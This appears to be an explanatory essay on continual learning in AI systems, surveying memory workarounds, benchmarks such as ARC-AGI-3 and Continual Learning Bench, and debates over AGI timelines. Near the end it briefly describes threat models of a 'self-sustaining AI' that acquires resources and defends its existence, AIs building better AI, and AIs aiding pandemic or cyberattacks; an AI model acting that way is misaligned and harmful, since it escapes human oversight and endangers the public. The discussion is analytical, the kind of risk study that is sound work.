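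Notes can include programs, which preserve a procedure exactly, while a written description may leave out a step. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code while it played the games in ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols.

Some lessons, such as how a worn bearing sounds, are hard to write down. Notes can also cause a kind of forgetting. They need occasional shortening, and Inhar (2026) argues in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* that each rewrite can change how an agent responds to requests it used to handle well. Inhar proposes dividing the memory into modules, so that an update to one affects few requests that depend on the others.

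Periodic retraining on logs does change the weights, but only in a new version of the model. The developer collects records of past work, removes errors and private information, mixes the rest with older training data, and trains and tests a new release. This can carry over skills that are hard to express in words, and every user benefits. But if a new release comes every six months, the average delay before a lesson is included is three months. Lessons that matter to only one firm, such as which of its managers forgets receipts, may never belong in a model that everyone uses.

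### Changing the weights after release

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train while they leave the original weights alone. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. A common kind of adapter replaces W with

W + B × A

where B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns. The original table has 16 million weights and the adapter has 64,000, or 0.4 percent as many. A firm could train its own adapter on its own records, and removing the adapter would restore the original model exactly.

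However, an adapter affects every answer while it is switched on, so it can still damage old skills. An adapter trained on something new every night can also overwrite what it learned last month. *Agent-Dice* (2026) combines the weight changes from each task, discarding those that conflict and strengthening those that the tasks share. It performed well in tests on agents that operate screens and use software tools.

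In test-time training, a model keeps training while it reads, predicting the next piece of text and adjusting some of its weights to reduce the error. The weights then hold a compressed record of a long document, so the model needs to keep less of the text in its context window. The changes usually last only until the end of that input, so they help with a long task but not with the next one. A developer could keep the changes, but would then face the problem of forgetting again.

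Continual backpropagation, which Rich Sutton and colleagues developed, deals mainly with a different problem. A neural network trained for a long time on a changing series of tasks can become worse at learning anything new, because many of its units (the small elements that its weights connect) no longer do anything useful. The method tracks how much each unit contributes to the network's output. At intervals, it gives a few of the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disturb the output much. This keeps some units available for new learning.

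Sequoia Capital reports Sutton's view that the ideas behind this method can also solve catastrophic forgetting. Directing new learning into spare units would protect the ones in heavy use, but a unit can seem useless merely because it hasn't been used lately. For example, a bookkeeping model that measured usefulness over the past month might reset the units it needs for the annual accounts. A full solution therefore also needs a way to recognize rarely used skills that are worth keeping.

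### Whether a workaround closes the gap

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues say that many memory aids hide a missing ability. They object that long context windows require a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and fail when a task depends on weeks of experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

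The opposing view is that a workaround makes up for the missing ability if it works well enough, just as a pilot who uses a checklist is still a competent pilot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a related argument about testing. It recommends that evaluators use the same memory settings that OpenAI uses in training and in its products, because a score always reflects the surrounding software as well as the model.

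Hendrycks and colleagues' definition allows this reply. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which covers tasks such as retelling a story, carrying out a learned procedure when someone names it, and following a user's earlier corrections without a reminder. The task descriptions do not mention weights, so a system with excellent notes might pass if the grader counts the notes as part of the AI.

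If workarounds are brittle, they should fail as the work becomes longer or more varied, however the terms are defined. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" offers one reason to expect this. He argues that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. That is a strong argument against a system that never learns, but an agent can constantly update its notes too. The argument counts against notes only if the necessary updates are too numerous to read or impossible to put into words.

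### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents learn from a series of related problems. It has six tasks with 301 problems in all. Agents fix bugs in a single codebase, map which radio channels are in use, estimate patients' survival in a series of studies, query an unfamiliar database, play poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecast furniture sales. Each task has hidden regularities that an agent can discover only by working on it. Domain experts checked that the tasks were realistic and that earlier problems could help with later ones.

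In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The table and column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

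A high reward could come from learning or from a model that was good at databases to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run the same system again, erasing its memory before every problem, and calculate

normalized gain = (R_memory − R_reset)/(R_max − R_reset)

where R_memory is the average reward with memory, R_reset is the average without it, and R_max is the highest possible reward. Suppose an agent without memory saves 20 percent of its queries, one with memory saves 60 percent, and the maximum is 100 percent. Memory has then provided 40 of the 80 points available, a gain of 50 percent.

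The table shows some of the average gains across the six tasks. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and Mem0 extracts memories from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts long conversations.

| What the system keeps | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Compacted history (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
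| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| A playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats systems designed to manage memory. The evidence is mixed. With GPT-5.4, full history and Mem0 had almost the same gain, and the margin of error for full history was 9 points either way. The task sequences also favor full history because they contain only 12 to 120 problems, so much of the record can stay in the context window, which would not be possible over a year of work.

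Gain can also be misleading on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2 percent with notes, partly because it did badly without them, but its reward with notes was only slightly better than that of GPT-5.4 without memory.

Systems that never change their weights still face a trade-off between keeping old lessons and learning new ones. Asawa and colleagues measure stability by the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older lessons can help. They measure plasticity by the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet with notes was the most stable but adapted less to new conditions. Sonnet with its full history adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

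The gains also varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65 percent in sales forecasting and 44 percent in the database task. In the survival task, even the top-ranked system barely improved, apparently because of misleading correlations in the studies. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

A gain of 25 percent does not show how far these systems are from human learning, because the benchmark does not yet include scores for people. The figures are also dated, since in late November 2026 the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* had no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. According to Snorkel AI, the data company that helps run the benchmark, Anthropic has since used it to show that its newer Fable model does better than systems built on Opus or Sonnet.

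### When earlier work is reusable

Memory can help only if earlier tasks contain something useful for later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this by arranging tasks in two kinds of sequence. In a compositional stream, the solution to one task is designed to be reusable in a later one. For example, an agent writes a sorting function and later needs it inside a larger program. In a naive stream, the order doesn't guarantee any such connection. The tasks cover coding, deep research (finding and combining evidence from many documents), and language understanding and reasoning.

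The coding results below come from Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*. ReAct is an agent design that alternates between reasoning and acting. It does not store past tasks, so it serves as a baseline. The researchers' own system, MemProbe, stores past attempts, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences.

| Agent design | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
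|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | 66.7% | 43.1% |
| ExpRAG | 62.5% | 39.6% |
| ReMem | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| ReAct (no memory) | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |

MemProbe scored 21.9 points above ReAct in the compositional stream, where earlier work was reusable, and 1.7 below it in the naive one. None of the seven memory designs beat ReAct in the naive stream, and ExpRAG, the second best in the compositional stream, fell 5.2 points behind it. Irrelevant memories can evidently lower scores. Someone who tested these designs only on loosely related tasks would have concluded that memory was useless.

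Real jobs probably fall between the two streams. A bookkeeper's months resemble one another, but nobody arranges them so that each task prepares for the next. *ContinualSkillBench* orders 100 connected subtasks by difficulty in each of five fields. It similarly found that working through them in sequence generally helped, though how much it helped varied greatly with the model and the field.

### Practice at a board game

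The most striking recent progress is in Epoch AI's board game test. Earthborne Rangers is a little-known game in which the player explores a wilderness. The part that Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. An agent plays eight practice games and then two scored games, and the better score counts. The agent can take notes, which are its only reliable way to keep specific information when the software compacts its history.

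Epoch AI measures learning as a model's score with practice minus its score when it plays only the two scored games. In July 2026, practice made no measurable difference or made scores worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch observed that more capable models also took better notes. According to jc-aiwiki, notes helped Fable 5 about three times as much as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's test with the card game Slay the Spire, though this is a single test by the model's developer.

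GPT-6 Astra now beats the median person on average and occasionally matches the best, but part of its lead may come from playing well from the start rather than from learning. Like the best human player, it also found a way to avoid much of the game's difficulty by exploiting one card. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of a single trick.

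The agents' learning seems to level off soon. Epoch tried giving models 18 games instead of 10 and dropped the longer runs because the extra practice had little effect. An outside audit in July found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a developer who built regular reorganization into a product might get more learning from the same model.

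### Memory within one game

ARC-AGI-3 shows most clearly how far a lack of memory can limit an otherwise capable model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where it kept only its own notes, and 99.9 percent in an alternative that also preserved its reasoning between requests. The two scores used different settings for how much the model reasons, so a fair comparison needs the scores that ARC Prize published for every setting.

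| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same reasoning effort, the model scored between 36 and 81 points higher in the alternative set-up than in the standard one. The run at maximum effort also cost less, at $17,000 instead of about $26,000. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard set-up but made almost no difference in the alternative. Extra reasoning therefore partly substituted for memory, probably because the model could work out again what it had lost.

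OpenAI had found the cause of a similar gap in July, when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model could see its earlier moves but had little idea of the plan behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

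The difference between the two models fits the idea of a moving bottleneck. Better memory raised Astra's score almost to the maximum, while Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average person. Memory must therefore have been Astra's main limitation, whereas Sol had other weaknesses too. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of games.

ARC Prize defends its standard set-up as a common basis for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports results from both set-ups. The alternative set-up better shows what Astra can do in practice, while the standard one tests how well the model can choose what to write down when its notes have to replace its reasoning.

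Neither result shows lasting learning. The model kept its reasoning and notes only within a single game, and its weights did not change. Human testers spent about ten minutes on each game, so the test also covers a much shorter period than a job. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a firm, whose rules, staff and customers change. To test for lasting learning, researchers would give the model a related game weeks later, after many unrelated ones, and compare it with a fresh copy. If the original model had learned something lasting, it would need fewer actions than the copy and would still be good at the earlier games.

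### Systems already in use

Among widely used products, coding agents are a clear example of memory built around a fixed model. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI changed how its coding agent Codex handles long sessions. Earlier models summarized their work each time the context window filled, and every summary could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can now keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks.

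Codex thus combines notes with retrieval. This should help with a difficult bug or a large rewrite, where the agent needs to remember what it has already tried. But the lessons are stored only as text from that work, so the underlying model doesn't become a better programmer for its next user. Anthropic has also worked on memory of this kind, but by training the model to use it. Snorkel AI describes Anthropic's approach with Fable as training the model to draw general rules from its experience and manage its own memory.

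Companies also sell continual learning for much narrower jobs. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec Software has added a continual learning feature to its image-recognition tools for factories, so that the tools can adapt when production changes. A factory can test an updated inspection model on a tray of good and faulty parts before using it, but there is no equally simple way to check that an updated general-purpose model has kept all its earlier abilities.

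## Forecasts that date AGI by its slowest capability, and the replies

Notes and preserved reasoning help AI models for hours or days, but the tests so far do not show whether a model can keep learning a job for months, as an employee does. Some forecasters therefore estimate when AGI will arrive by asking when this ability will. Their argument has four premises:

1. AGI requires continual learning.
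2. Nothing else can stand in for it.
3. Current systems lack it.
4. It will arrive later than everything else AGI requires.

If all four are true, AGI arrives when continual learning does. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be 41 percent sure that all four are true. A false premise could move the date in either direction. AGI could come sooner if notes can replace continual learning, but it will come later if some other ability takes even longer to develop.

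### Patel's case

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the argument in a widely read essay in June 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show, and rated them 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors also made mistakes when they were new, but they became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, while the models did not improve. He wrote that "the lack of continual learning is a huge huge problem."

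Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before playing. Patel thought no notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt, and that users could teach a model only through such notes.

He would accept an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts by email. He would accept the same odds on 2032 for an AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months as his video editor, such an AI would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

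Both dates rest on loose analogies. Patel thought AI's use of computers was about where its use of language had been with GPT-2, an early model that came out four years before GPT-4. He saw no obvious way to make AI learn on the job, but he noted that seven years is a long time in AI, since the first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier. Engineers working on the EUV light source could extrapolate from several years of rising power, but Patel had no such record, so his 2032 date mainly reflects his uncertainty.

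Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, gave a similar date for AGI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls the remaining problems tractable but difficult. One is model collapse, in which a model that trains on its own output produces less and less varied material. Karpathy thinks this prevents language models from learning as people do. He also considers reinforcement learning terrible, though better than the alternatives.

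### Does AGI require continual learning?

Rich Sutton holds the strongest version of this premise. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital, and he finds it strange that the field needs a special term for it. He thinks a mind is always acting and learning, with no separate training phase. His account describes animals well, but it does not imply a date for AGI or show that a machine must work the same way to do the same things.

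*A Definition of AGI* lists human mental abilities, including long-term memory storage, so the premise is true under that kind of definition. Patel's case is about work, so it needs evidence about what jobs require. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small judgments, which change from day to day. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each of those judgments.

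The example shows only that some jobs require a worker to learn quickly from little evidence, not that most useful work does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that other weaknesses usually limited AI at the time. For instance, when AI systems failed at programming tasks that take a person three hours, where months of experience matter little, it was mostly because they were confused or bad at managing a series of steps.

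The premise is therefore more plausible when the definition of AGI covers more work. In December 2025 Patel suggested defining AGI as AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Such a system could lack few of the abilities that matter in even a tenth of those jobs.

### Can anything stand in for it?

Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He thinks the saxophone analogy underrates what a user can pass on to a model. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, search millions more, and build its own tools. The user can also restart the same "student" in the same state as often as necessary. He says that with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

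Mowshowitz has simpler remedies for Patel's everyday complaints. Patel found that a model began to pick up his style after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but lost what it had learned when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggests starting each session with a set of earlier corrections. Patel's coding agent undid a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, where the agent would read it. He adds that employers often spend years training people, and that few have put comparable effort into an AI.

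These remedies can substitute for particular skills, but somebody has to build each one, so much of the disagreement is about how much work that takes. Suppose a task takes a laboratory worker ten minutes a day, or about 40 hours a year. A workaround that takes a specialist 80 hours to build would take two years to save that much time. If an AI could build it with one hour of the worker's help, it would save that hour back in six working days. Greenblatt thought that an automated training loop run by the AI could probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

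If a longer context window could hold an employee's first six months of experience, separate workarounds would be unnecessary. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, explains why Patel doubts this. Meta's Llama 3 70B model needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context. During training, its weights stored only about 0.075 bits per token, some 35 million times less. At 20,000 tokens a day, six months of an AI bookkeeper's work would take up about 800 gigabytes for a single user.

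Patel also thinks that compression is part of learning, since an experienced worker retains a few insights and better intuition rather than a transcript of every day. Still, he accepts that developers already have several ways to shrink the stored context, and he doubts that model design is the main obstacle. The storage figures show that keeping everything takes a lot of storage with one older model, but they don't show that it is impossible.

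As of August 2026, Patel still held in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that an AI cannot do a whole job as well as a person by passing written notes from session to session. The large gains from better memory in ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against him, but those games last only minutes. A fair test would give an AI with good notes a real job for six months and compare it with a new employee.

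### Do current systems lack it?

Current systems don't learn continually as humans do, but some products already learn from use in a limited way. The code editor Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and Patel reports that it learns from more than 400 million requests a day. The model learns only this narrow skill, and every user gets the same updated version. Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users by changing its weights.

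According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the discussion in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said in the discussion that this becomes much harder when a developer keeps making small updates for one company or one task. After a few hundred updates, the model starts to lose older general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of these abilities but also adds little new knowledge.

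The participants expected developers to shorten the cycle anyway, from a new model every three months to one every week, every day and finally every hour, when they would consider continual learning solved. If this happened, the missing ability would not arrive with any single release.

Patel also came to expect gradual progress. He wrote in December 2025 that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. He expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

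His June 2026 essay describes a possible intermediate stage at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week, and the person then approves or rejects the result. If the person approves, the developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without the week's record as it made with it. This method, called on-policy self-distillation, is meant to move what the model learned in context into its weights. It needs no separate test of whether each answer was right, but it can teach only what the model learned during the week.

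If the ability improves gradually, a forecaster has to say how much of it AGI requires. An AI that needs a week of experience to learn what a person learns in a day might be good enough for accounting but not for running a political campaign. Two forecasters who expect the same progress each year could still give dates several years apart if they disagree about how much is required.

### Will it be the last to arrive?

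In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the gaps in GPT-5's abilities by the size of the advance needed to close each one. The smallest category is ordinary research and engineering. Next is a "standard breakthrough", an advance like OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is a "paradigm shift", on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The article uses the ten abilities from *A Definition of AGI*, which Adam Khoja coauthored.

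They expect ordinary work to fix the gaps in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and factual accuracy. They think only continual learning needs a standard breakthrough, and that nothing is likely to need a paradigm shift. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95 percent on the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

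A model with full marks in everything else would need just over 5 out of 10 for memory storage to reach that threshold, so Khoja's date is not a forecast of human-level continual learning. The sorting is also a matter of judgment. In October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could bring large improvements, but if they were wrong, understanding the physical world might take longer than memory.

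Forecasters could judge the size of each advance correctly and still not know how long it will take. Patel pointed out that two years passed between GPT-4 and the first reasoning model, although the idea seems simple in retrospect. Mowshowitz replied that most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that about four months were enough to carry it out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thought the lack of continual learning might be a limitation only "until one day someone discovers a magic trick". If he is right, several years without visible progress would be weak evidence of how much longer the wait will be.

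Patel himself gave a reason to doubt that continual learning will be the last capability to arrive. In December 2025 he noted that general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning had each once seemed sufficient for AGI, yet AI now had all three and still could not do most jobs. He expected the same to happen with continual learning, predicting that by 2030 AI would have made significant progress on it and he would be saying, "We also need X, Y, and Z thing". He therefore expected AGI in a decade or two, which could be well after 2032, his date for AI that learns on the job.

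Experts disagree about what X, Y and Z would be. Patel asked three researchers what the most likely reason would be if there had been no explosion of superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra named a lasting gap between success on benchmarks and in the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, named poor judgment in research and engineering. O'Neill suggested that further progress might need a fundamentally new kind of system that existing AI could not invent.

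### When AI speeds up AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay that their only serious disagreement was about when AI would learn on the job. Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 50%. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first, which would speed up research so much that a method otherwise likely to come in 2032 would arrive within months.

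Patel at first rejected such arguments. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would discover how to build AGI while lacking learning abilities that children have. By November 2026 he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

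In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks current systems lack something essential. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". He now thinks, however, that an AI that is excellent at AI research could find the missing abilities without having them all itself. He expects such systems to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

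Patel was persuaded in large part by mathematics, where an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, although current systems have shown little sign that they can ask deep new questions. He thinks AI research rewards the same persistence and breadth of knowledge, because companies mainly want methods that work and care little about theory. Researchers can also measure the results, for example by how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that choosing measures that a model cannot game is most of the work of building AGI. Her objection is especially strong for learning on the job, where it may take months to find out whether a worker has learned the right things.

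AI is already speeding up AI research. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The underlying estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

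The estimate depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

Anthropic's own figures suggest the same. In September 2026 the company estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Claude models, and people still supervised the work. It also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

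The table shows how a faster pace would change Patel's older forecast. It assumes that, at the old pace, human-level continual learning was still 4 to 9 years away at the end of 2026.

| Speed of research compared with the old pace | Remaining wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 to 9 years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 to 6.4 years | Late 2029 to spring 2033 |
| 2 times | 2 to 4.5 years | End of 2028 to mid-2031 |
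| 3 times | 1.3 to 3 years | Spring 2028 to end of 2029 |

A steady doubling would be enough to move the early end of Patel's range to Kokotajlo's date. The pace could also keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.)

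However, the table assumes that research on continual learning speeds up as much as the rest. METR's measurements, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, cannot show this. If the index's benchmarks don't test whether a model retains what it learned a month earlier, the index could rise twice as fast without any progress on that ability.

Some of the work may also be impossible to speed up. Suppose continual learning needs four years of research and two years of trials in real jobs. Doubling the speed of research would shorten the total from six years to four, and even instant research would leave two years of trials. Simulated workplaces could shorten the trials, but only if they were realistic enough to replace real ones.

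In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a different objection. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but does not think it will make models "dramatically different in nature". His view is compatible with rapid progress on continual learning if that mainly needs many experiments with known ideas, but faster engineering would help less if it needs a new idea.

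The disagreement has narrowed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, while Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, puts it at about 20 percent. Both consider the risk large enough to need a plan.

### How the definition moves the date

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

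The society, an organization of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with proposed tests for general intelligence. The results were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of a set of research mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on a test of automating business tasks. Nobody had directly evaluated the model on several of the other proposed tests. The society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

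It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, and Astra had helped check the solution. Whether this counts toward AGI depends on whether one system must have every ability or a company's models can be judged together.

A test can also tolerate missing abilities. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims for language models, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Under that rule, a single missing ability prevents a system from passing only if it makes the system fail at least three tasks.

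Other researchers thought essential abilities were missing. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from much less reading. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do.

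The next table puts these claims beside the forecasts.

| What has to exist | Who said so | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that can do tasks it was not trained for | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Already here |
| AGI, with no definition given | Brockman and Huang, September 2026 | Already here |
| A score above 95 percent across ten human abilities | Khoja, October 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
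| AI that surpasses top experts at all mental work on a computer | Schulman, September 2026 | Perhaps 2029 or 2030 |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
| AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 |
| AI that can fully automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Patel, December 2025 | Within a decade or two |
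| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 |

Different definitions explain much, but not all, of the spread in forecast dates. Patel's newest forecast sets a higher standard than his June 2025 one but has an earlier date, because he changed his mind about the pace of research. Schulman and Erdil also seem to disagree about more than definitions, since computer work makes up much of what full automation would require.

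### Effects that could come before AGI

AI could transform or endanger much of the world before it has every ability that AGI requires. *A Definition of AGI* lists several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. A "pandemic AI" could design and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A "cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. A "self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A "recursive AI" could develop more advanced AI without human help.

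None of these has to match an educated adult in all ten abilities. An AI that attacks power grids doesn't need a sense of rhythm, and it might do a great deal of damage in a single session even if it remembered nothing afterward. An AI can therefore be dangerous because of its strongest abilities even when its weakest one keeps it from counting as AGI.

An attack can also have weak links, however. To cause a pandemic, an AI must produce a pathogen as well as design one, and failure at any essential step would stop it. But human accomplices could perform the steps that the AI could not, so an AI that falls short of the definition of AGI could still be dangerous. Developers can protect against such attacks by keeping at least one essential step difficult.

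Charles Jones thinks weak links "may actually speed up the risks" of AI, because defenders must protect every system when an attacker needs only one way in. If an organization has 100 systems, each with an independent 99 percent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is 63 percent.

A recursive AI would matter most for the date of AGI. If AI research requires months of accumulated experience, then, as Patel once believed, the lack of continual learning could delay recursive AI too. If frequent retraining and good records are enough for research, recursive AI could come before AGI and help develop whatever AGI still lacked.

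Large economic effects could also come before AI gains its slowest capability. In June 2025 Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. Mowshowitz thought even AI of that level would transform the economy, because people would reorganize their work around what it could do. Even Patel's limit allows for the loss of millions of jobs without any AI that can learn on the job.
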